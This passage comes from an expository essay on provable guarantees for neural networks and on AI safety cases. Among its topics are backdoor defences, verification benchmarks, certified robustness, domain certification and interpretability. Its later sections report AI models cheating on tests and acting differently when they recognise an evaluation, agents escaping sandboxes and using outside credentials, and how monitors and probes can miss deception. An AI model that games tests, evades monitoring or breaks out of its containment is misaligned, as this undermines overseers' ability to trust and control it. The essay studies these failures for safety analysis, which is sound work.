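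Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of $n$ inputs. To find the output for an input $x^*$, the defender draws two random points that lie on a line with $x^*$, asks the suspect model about those points, and extends the line to $x^*$. Each point, taken alone, is a typical random input, so the model is usually accurate there. The defender repeats this and takes the median. For some fixed function $g$ that doesn't depend on the suspect model, the result $y$ satisfies

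$$\forall x^*:\quad \Pr\big[\,|y - g(x^*)| > \delta\,\big] \;\leq\; \mathrm{negl}(s)$$

where $s$ is a security parameter and the probability comes only from the defender's own random choices. The method thus turns good average accuracy into a guarantee for every input. It would correct an accidental failure just as well as a planted one, because it doesn't matter why the model is wrong at $x^*$.

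The guarantee depends on knowing that the true answers are nearly linear and that inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region. The defender needs no assumptions about the model and can check its average accuracy on a modest random sample. But the basic method multiplies the model's typical error by about $n$, the number of input variables. For polynomials of degree $d$, the factor is about $(nd^2)^d$, leaving out constants. With 100 variables and degree 3, that is over 700 million, so the original model would have to be extremely accurate.

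A different method handles yes-or-no functions that consist of a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then remeasures their strength on trusted data. Nobody knows of a comparable description of the right answers for a language model. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in practice.

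Randomised smoothing, a common defence that averages a model's answers over small random changes to the input, gives less protection. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be and the true answers vary smoothly. The 2024 paper argues that an attacker who targets a particular input can also corrupt the answers for the inputs around it, which makes the average wrong too.

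### Watching training or restricting the network

The inspector in the theorems sees only a finished network, so another reply is to give the inspector information about how the network was made. ARC plans to watch training, and considers this necessary for any tool that has to withstand an adversary. Christiano and colleagues' construction for circuits gives a reason for hope, because a defender who had seen the secret the attacker used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger.

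Watching the training steps isn't always enough, however. In the Random Fourier Features attack, every step is correct and the random numbers pass every efficient test, so the observer also has to know how the numbers were generated. The client could supply them, the trainer could prove that they came from the right distribution, or several parties could generate them jointly, which works if at least one is honest.

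Existing methods can prove that a computation followed its instructions, but they require considerably more work from the trainer than the training alone. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this approach suits a client who specifies the training and only rents computing power. It is much harder to apply when the client is paying for the trainer's expertise, because there is no agreed procedure to check. For a downloaded model, a record of the training may not exist.

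The remaining option is to accept only kinds of networks that leave little room to hide a backdoor. A buyer could refuse every obfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem would then not apply, but the buyer would also turn away honest developers who obfuscate. If a public rule fixed the hidden layer's weights in advance, an attacker could not hide a pattern in them. Gross proposed replacing random arrangements with designed ones to shorten proofs, and this might also make patterns harder to hide.

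This reply assumes that the restricted networks are still capable enough to be worth using and that defence is feasible for them. Defence is feasible for decision trees, at least on uniform inputs, but not for general circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open the intermediate case of circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Under a standard assumption, no efficient program can learn these circuits from examples, so a defence would probably have to use the circuit's mechanism.

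## Guarantees that hold for part of the input space or part of the system

Developers can make a proof easier by narrowing what it covers. Instead of proving a property of a large network on every input, they can prove it for inputs close to a given one, for an averaged version of the network, or for a small checker that decides which outputs to let through. They can also train a different kind of network that leaves less to explain. The methods that scale to the largest models guarantee nothing about how the model itself computes its answers.

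### Carrying ranges through a network

The usual claim about inputs close to a given one concerns one input $x$ and a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\forall x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon:\quad m(x') > 0$$

Bound propagation can prove that no change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each number in a given input makes the network wrong. It calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron can take under such changes.

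Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and this margin:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

On the input (2, 1), the margin is 1.5. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.6, then $x_1$ lies between 1.4 and 2.6, and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 1.6, so $h_1$ lies between 1.8 and 4.2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 2.2. The lowest margin these ranges allow is $1.8 - 2.2 - 0.5 = -0.9$, so the proof fails.

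The true minimum is 0.3. The neuron $h_1$ reaches its lowest value only when $x_1$ is 1.4, and $h_2$ reaches its highest only when $x_1$ is 2.6, so no input produces both. Treating the ranges as unrelated ignores this constraint, and in a deep network the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

Better programs carry formulas instead of plain ranges. If a ReLU is on for every allowed input, it simply passes its input along, so shared terms can cancel in later layers. If it may be on or off, the program encloses it between straight lines. The input to $h_2$ ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, so

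$$h_2 \leq \frac{2.2}{2.4}\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2)$$

With this line in place of $h_2$, the margin is at least 0.2, and the proof succeeds. The program can also treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, which gives the exact minimum of 0.3. Speaking to Filan, Gross described earlier proofs about networks as "interval propagation and case analysis".

The number of cases can double with every ReLU. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. For a condition such as "a or b or c", where each variable is 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \max(0,\,1 - a - b - c)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values for all $n$ conditions, so its output can reach $n$ only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that was fast on every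 ReLU network could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. But the theorem is about the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Their program splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary, which avoids checking all $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This guarantee covers a whole range of distances, angles and speeds, not just the neighbourhood of one input. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write down the dangerous region directly.

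### What verification programs can handle

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives each program a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

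The networks behind these totals are mostly small. The largest, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million weights, but its inclusion doesn't mean that any program settled its 18 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's vision transformers, which have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The allowed change to each number in an image is 1/255 of the brightness range.

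Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but this lowers its accuracy. One set of 2026 problems came from six image classifiers trained this way. The table shows four of these classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and network | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
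| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At a change of 2/255, the wide network has the lower proven accuracy, but it may be more robust. If every image on which the prover timed out were safe, the wide network's true robust accuracy would be 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the standard one. The proven accuracy depends on how much computation the prover is given as well as on the network.

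Each proof also covers a tiny region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a box that allows each to change by 2/255 fills roughly one part in $10^{5500}$ of the input space. Nearly all of that space is meaningless noise, but a new photograph of the same object will almost certainly fall outside the box.

Accepting a result as "proved" requires some trust in the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Rounding is also a problem. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another.

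For text, even choosing the region is difficult. Another benchmark in the competition uses classifiers with about 4,000 weights, which its creators suggest using to screen inputs to larger models. Each classifier reads a sentence as a list of 30 numbers produced by a separate language model. The benchmark's creators generate paraphrases of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The program then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, because its position depends on the language model, which is unverified.

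### Averaging over random noise

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use randomised smoothing to build a new classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$, without analysing the network. To classify $x$, $g$ adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the input and returns the answer that $f$ gives most often.

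Suppose $f$ gives answer A on noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p$, which is more than one half. Somebody then moves the input by a vector $\delta$. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the classifier for which the probability of A falls furthest. It divides the input space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the move takes the input towards the other side. For that classifier, the new probability is

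$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function and $\|\delta\|$ is the ordinary straight-line length of the move. This stays above one half, and $g$ therefore keeps its answer, for every move shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.99, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this radius covers any change to a single value. But a change of size 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a VGG16 input alters each by only 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

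The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it works even if nobody can explain any of the network's weak mechanisms. Inputs on which these mechanisms all push the output in the same direction have little effect if they fill only a small part of the neighbourhood, because the predictions on the other noisy copies outvote them. But the guarantee applies only to $g$. The original classifier may still fail on $x$ itself, and a developer who deploys $f$ without the averaging gets no guarantee.

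Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If the network classifies all of 10,000 noisy copies as A, $p$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is 1.60. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

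This takes a lot of computation, but the amount doesn't depend on how complicated the network is. Cohen and colleagues could therefore apply the method to ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs, and certified 49 per cent accuracy against changes of length up to 0.5. The method doesn't apply directly to language models, because adding normally distributed noise to a list of words has no obvious meaning.

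### Limiting what a language model can output

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) changes the system around a language model to prove a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Its example is a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud, however a user words the request.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model $L$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A small guide model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted domain, gives a probability to the same answer without seeing the prompt. The system accepts the answer only if

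$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \leq kN$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $k$ sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the system tries again, and after $T$ failures it refuses. Write $M(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the whole system returns $y$. Emde and colleagues prove that

$$\forall x:\quad M(y \mid x) \;\leq\; 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y)$$

The chance of producing $y$ in $T$ attempts is at most $T$ times $L(y \mid x)$, and the system can return $y$ only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, so the chance of returning $y$ is at most $T \, 2^{kN} G(y)$. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt $x$, so no jailbreak can raise it. For a 20-token answer about tax fraud to which the guide gives an average probability of 1 per cent per token, with $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, the bound is $(4 \times 0.01)^{20}$, or about $10^{-28}$.

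That is the probability of one exact text, and there are very many ways to explain tax fraud. If $10^{30}$ different answers each had an upper bound of $10^{-28}$, the bounds would add up to more than 1 and so would not limit the total probability. Emde and colleagues recognise that summing over all forbidden texts is impractical. They define their domain certificate by the highest bound on any single forbidden text and, in practice, check it on a finite dataset of such texts. They suggest that a service with ten requests a second should aim for about $10^{-9}$ if one such answer a year is acceptable. But that limit applies to each text separately, so with 1,000 listed texts the total probability could be 1,000 times as high.

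The inequality does offer a way to bound the total. If $F_N$ is the set of forbidden answers with $N$ tokens, adding up the bounds gives

$$\forall x:\quad \Pr[y \in F_N \mid x] \;\leq\; 2^{kN}\, T\, G(F_N)$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the probability that the guide alone produces a forbidden answer of that length. A question about the worst prompt has become a question about a tail probability, for a small model that receives no prompt. But the multiplier for 20 tokens with $k = 2$ is about $10^{12}$. Even a billion samples from the guide without a forbidden answer would show only that $G(F_N)$ is below about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, which is far too high to be useful. A much lower figure would have to come from the kinds of rare-output estimate described earlier, with all their assumptions, or from a guide that cannot produce such text by design.

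The proof does not depend on the size of the main model. In one experiment, on Shakespeare's plays, Emde and colleagues paired Gemma-2-2b, which has over two billion weights, with a guide that has 33.7 million. The drawbacks are repeated attempts and wrongly refused answers, since the guide judges an answer without knowing the question. The certificate also covers only an answer's topic, so dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot could be well within the permitted domain.

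### A verified checker around an unverified model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a much more general version of this idea. The systems they describe have three components besides the AI model. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

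Suppose an unverified AI model proposes an action $a$. A checker would allow it only if the verifier could show that

$$\Pr_{W}\big[\text{specification violated} \mid a\big] \;\leq\; \varepsilon$$

where $W$ is the world model. The AI model can be as large and obscure as its developer likes. It may even contain an undetectable backdoor, because every proposal still has to pass the check.

The difficulty is then in the other components. If there is a probability $\delta$ that the world model leaves out something that matters, the real probability of harm can be as high as $\varepsilon + \delta$. Someone who puts $\delta$ at 1 per cent can therefore only bound the probability of harm at about 1 per cent, even if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-9}$. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a world model that covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the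 side of caution. The model doesn't have to cover the whole world, but for an AI that talks to millions of people or writes software, the relevant effects include much of human behaviour.

Some small systems already have all the components. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether controllers for simple machines with two to six state variables stay safe from every state in a bounded space, with the equations of motion built into the problem. Another tests the stability of a simplified drone, using a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. A proof of stability for this approximation doesn't guarantee that the drone is stable unless somebody also bounds the approximation error.

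Testing the world model on ordinary data would not supply that bound. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted results may favour actions for which the predictions are wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that can be formally analysed, and points to methods that measure how much a simplified model differs from the original. The paper is a research proposal, and measuring the error over typical situations would still not bound it in rare ones.

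The specification is just as hard to write for open-ended tasks. A rule like "stay 500 feet from other aircraft" can be stated in numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice, and Emde and colleagues' method reduced even "off topic" to a finite list of examples. The proposal therefore looks most promising where engineers already have good equations and clear limits, as in aircraft control or power grids.

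### Training a network with fewer connections

The other way to narrow a claim is to change the network. Gross proposed noise suppression, which removes useless parts after training, to make proofs shorter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limit the connections from the start of training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

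Researchers at OpenAI trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well under mean ablation of everything else. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

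Another circuit decides how many brackets to close after a list. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation therefore revealed a failure that the task's average score did not show.

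Sparsity makes models much less capable. For a given total model size, more zero weights make the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Increasing the model's size improves both, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

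Neither result is a worst-case guarantee. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation and also show that performance collapses without the circuits, but both are evidence about average behaviour on the chosen tasks. Some of the neurons also respond to other things in ordinary code.

Sparsity should still make bounds easier in principle. Replacing the 10,000 weak mechanisms of the earlier example with ten independent contributions of 0.316 would leave the standard deviation at 1 but shrink the worst case from −100 to −3.16, well within a margin of 10. Real sparse networks have many layers, so bounds could still grow from layer to layer. Attempting a compact proof for one of these circuits would be a good test of whether sparsity helps in practice.

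A guarantee about a sparse model would not automatically apply to the dense model that a company deploys. Gao and colleagues have trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translation layers, or "bridges", that convert each model's activations into the other's. The results are preliminary. To carry a proof from the sparse model to the dense one, somebody would have to bound the translation error, which is also an unexplained remainder, on every input.

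## What an incomplete explanation can contribute to a safety case

Companies release large language models even though nobody can yet prove that one is safe on every input. Some now try to justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An explanation that covers only part of a network can supply some of that evidence, but how much it adds depends on what the developer claims.

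Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible", and would ideally like a safety case to bound the probability of catastrophe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody first has to decide what risk is acceptable. A safety case can also address a single danger. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) outlines one for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

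### What each kind of evidence can support

| Claim | Inputs covered | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network contains a harmful mechanism | Those on which somebody has triggered it | The experiment changed that mechanism and nothing else that matters | Evidence that something else caused the harm |
| A search found no harmful mechanism | Those used in the search | The search would probably have found one | A similar mechanism that the search misses |
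| $N$ clean tests put the failure rate below about $3/N$ | The tested distribution | The model behaves in use as it did in the tests, and the judge notices every failure | A failure that occurs only in use |
| The failure rate is about $p$, by a rare-output estimate | The studied distribution | The samples include every important kind of failure, or the fitted curve continues into the tail | A kind of failure that the samples missed |
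| No further structure matters | The stated distribution | Parts with no known connection are independent | A common cause |
| The network never fails, by a proof | Every input in the stated set | The proof is sound and its definition of failure is right | A harmful answer outside the definition, or an input outside the set |

The claim that no further structure matters is defeasible, which means it stands only until somebody finds a reason against it. A developer can still use the claim in a safety case, but the case must include evidence about how thoroughly people have looked for such a reason.

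Real safety cases combine several kinds of claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
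4. Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about monitoring, which covers reasoning that nobody has seen yet. The claim about internal use looks the easiest to check because it concerns a finite record of what the model did, but a record with no attempts is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed an attempt.

### A million clean tests and a billion queries a day

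Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that will answer a billion queries a day. It has tested a million queries drawn at random from the expected traffic, and none produced a harmful answer. The $3/N$ rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day.

This may be good enough if a failure is a rude reply. The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on the setting tolerating some errors, which is one of its four main claims. If each failure could help someone build a weapon, the company might accept no more than one a year, or a rate of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ per query. Showing this by testing alone would take about 1.1 trillion queries without a failure, which is three years of traffic.

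To claim a lower rate without those tests, the company must add an assumption. With importance sampling, it could measure a known kind of failure at a rate of $10^{-12}$, but it would have to assume that there are no other kinds. If it extrapolates from ordinary activations, it assumes that the fitted curve stays accurate at probabilities about a million times smaller than any it can observe. A certificate for a narrower claim requires a formal definition of a harmful answer and must cover the queries that users send.

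With a heuristic explanation, the company has to assume that it has not overlooked a common cause. Suppose the failure rate is negligible if the explanation is complete, but the company sees a 1 per cent chance of a hidden trigger that makes the assistant fail on one query in a million. An assistant with this trigger would pass all of the million tests 37 per cent of the time, so passing them lowers the chance of a trigger only to about 0.4 per cent. Averaging over both possibilities, the company should still expect 3.7 failures a day.

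Suppose researchers search the network with a method that would find such a trigger nine times out of ten, and they find nothing. The average drops to 0.37 failures a day, or about 135 a year. The method would have to find such triggers more than 99.9 per cent of the time to bring the average down to one failure a year.

In this example, the search provides the same amount of evidence as 2.3 million further clean tests. If the trigger affected only one query in a billion, the search would match 2.3 billion tests, provided that rarity doesn't make the mechanism harder to find in the weights. Internal evidence is therefore most useful compared with testing when failures are very rare, even if the explanation behind it is incomplete.

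### When a model can recognise a test

The figure of 3,000 failures a day also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, an assumption that has already failed in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

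More troublingly, the model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative, and peralice chose this line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier work. But if the company's assistant also failed five times as often outside tests, its clean test record would allow 15,000 failures a day, and if it recognised every test, the record would put no limit on failures in use.

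Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose of the evaluation or a wrong one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the line added there also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

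### Finding a mechanism and finding none

Let $B$ again be the set of inputs on which something bad happens. To show that $B$ is not empty, a researcher needs a single example:

$$\exists x:\; x \in B \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \forall x:\; x \notin B$$

A researcher can show that a particular mechanism causes the harm by switching it off and checking that the harm stops, without explaining the rest of the network. But to show that no harmful mechanism exists, the researcher has to account for whatever remains unexplained, including any combination of weak mechanisms that has not yet occurred.

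The strength of the evidence from a failed search therefore depends on how likely the search was to find a harmful mechanism if one was present. Developers could measure that likelihood by planting harmful mechanisms in copies of a model and asking researchers to find them. In the deployment example, the search had to succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would have to find about 4,000 planted mechanisms without missing any. Planted mechanisms may also be easier to find than accidental ones, and the cryptographic results show that some planted ones are infeasible to find from the weights.

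### Nanda's argument

In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability is unlikely to provide highly reliable evidence that an advanced model is not deceptive. Nanda runs a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He was responding to a view he had once held, that developers must look inside a model because a deceptive one can easily imitate good behaviour, while faking its internal reasoning would be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed a related hope in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that developers who could look inside models "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks".

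Nanda accepts the criticism of behavioural tests but calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor", because interpretability has equally deep problems. Networks store many features in overlapping sets of neurons, and even the best tools for separating them leave errors. He doubts that interpretability can prove a model contains no deceptive mechanism, asking, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and thinks neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to achieve that for superintelligent systems.

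He also asks whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough. The answer also depends on how many mechanisms remain unexplained. Suppose each weak mechanism can shift the margin by up to 0.01. If a network has 10,000 mechanisms and researchers understand 99.9 per cent of them, the other ten can lower the margin by at most 0.1. If it has a million, the same percentage leaves 1,000 unexplained, which could lower the margin by up to 10.

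One reader suggested avoiding the problem by running only the part of the model that people understand and discarding the rest, along with any deceptive circuit in it. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts it describes. Such a replacement can still lose much of the original model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model without its error nodes, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

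Nanda also had a worry that applies even at 99.9 per cent understanding: "I don't know what may emerge from combining many things that individually make sense." Weak mechanisms pose this problem, because researchers could understand each one on its own and still not know whether some input makes them all push the output in the same direction. But he said his main concern was whether anyone could reach that level of understanding at all.

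One of the other replies challenging *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results in every available test, telling them apart may require internal evidence, even if that evidence is unreliable. Another argued that developers don't need a complete list of a model's mechanisms, because it would be enough to know whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling from one model to the next. A claim about that trend is much easier to support, but it relies on developers being able to correct the trend before a model does serious harm.

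Nanda considered reading a model's written reasoning a more promising first step than interpretability. A researcher in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are deceptive, thought Nanda relied too much on this method. The researcher expected future models to reason in ways that people cannot read, and also doubted that internal evidence alone would convince others that a model was deceptive. If that doubt is correct, even a correct discovery of a harmful mechanism might not stop a release until somebody also demonstrated the harmful behaviour.

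Another commenter asked about probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a chosen property in a model's activations, and mentioned a deception probe with a reported accuracy of 95 to 99 per cent. Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. Even 99 per cent would not be enough for the company with a billion daily queries. If 3,000 answers a day were harmful, a probe with 99 per cent accuracy would catch 2,970 of them but also flag about ten million harmless ones.

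Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, because it may catch failures that other methods miss. His team has accordingly moved from trying to understand models completely towards methods it can test on practical safety tasks, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes".

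### How developers use internal evidence

In recent documents, Anthropic and OpenAI treat internal evidence in roughly this way, as a supplement to testing and monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore changed because of observed behaviour rather than a mechanism found in the weights.

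Anthropic used interpretability to check whether its behavioural tests were trustworthy when it audited the next version, Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence links the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

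Here the internal evidence weakens the safety case by casting doubt on the assumption that tests resemble use. The remaining 57 per cent of transcripts don't show that the model was unaware, since a score from 2 to 5 can mean either weak evidence of awareness or awareness that the investigator could not link to any action. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the test results for it.

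According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, down from 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The model may be better behaved, better at recognising such tests, or both. Anthropic concedes that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, but still rates the risk as low. It bases its assessment on interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

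OpenAI's guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), concern an earlier stage. They propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases only as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability.

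The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that ask developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records and run live monitoring that can pause a training run. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. None of these measures requires an explanation of how the model computes its actions. The guidelines don't cover use of the model after training, inside or outside the company.

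OpenAI uses some evidence from inside its models in its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes run first, other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and finally agents read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. This order suits probes that raise many false alarms, because the later steps can dismiss those alarms.

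OpenAI tested the system by replaying its records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built these safeguards after the incident, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. The monitoring also caught a live escape in September within 15 minutes, which is better evidence, although it is a single case.

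In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and depends on several layers of protection. The value of these layers depends on the same presumption of independence as a heuristic estimate. Suppose the company's assistant produces 3,000 harmful answers a day, and two monitors each miss one in 1,000 of them. About one harmful answer a year gets past both monitors if their misses are independent, but about three a day do if they miss the same answers. An interpretability method with a modest success rate can therefore be very valuable, but it adds little if it misses the same cases as the other layers.

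### Flagging inputs that the model handles in an unusual way

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input when a model handles it through an unusual mechanism. *Heuristic explanations*, a short guide to ARC's research area, groups it with low probability estimation as a way to predict when a new input will lead to extreme behaviour. Anomaly detection checks each input as it arrives, so unlike low probability estimation, it doesn't require estimating the failure rate over a whole distribution in advance. It might also work with an incomplete explanation, as long as the explanation covers the model's usual mechanisms and any harmful behaviour has to use a different one.

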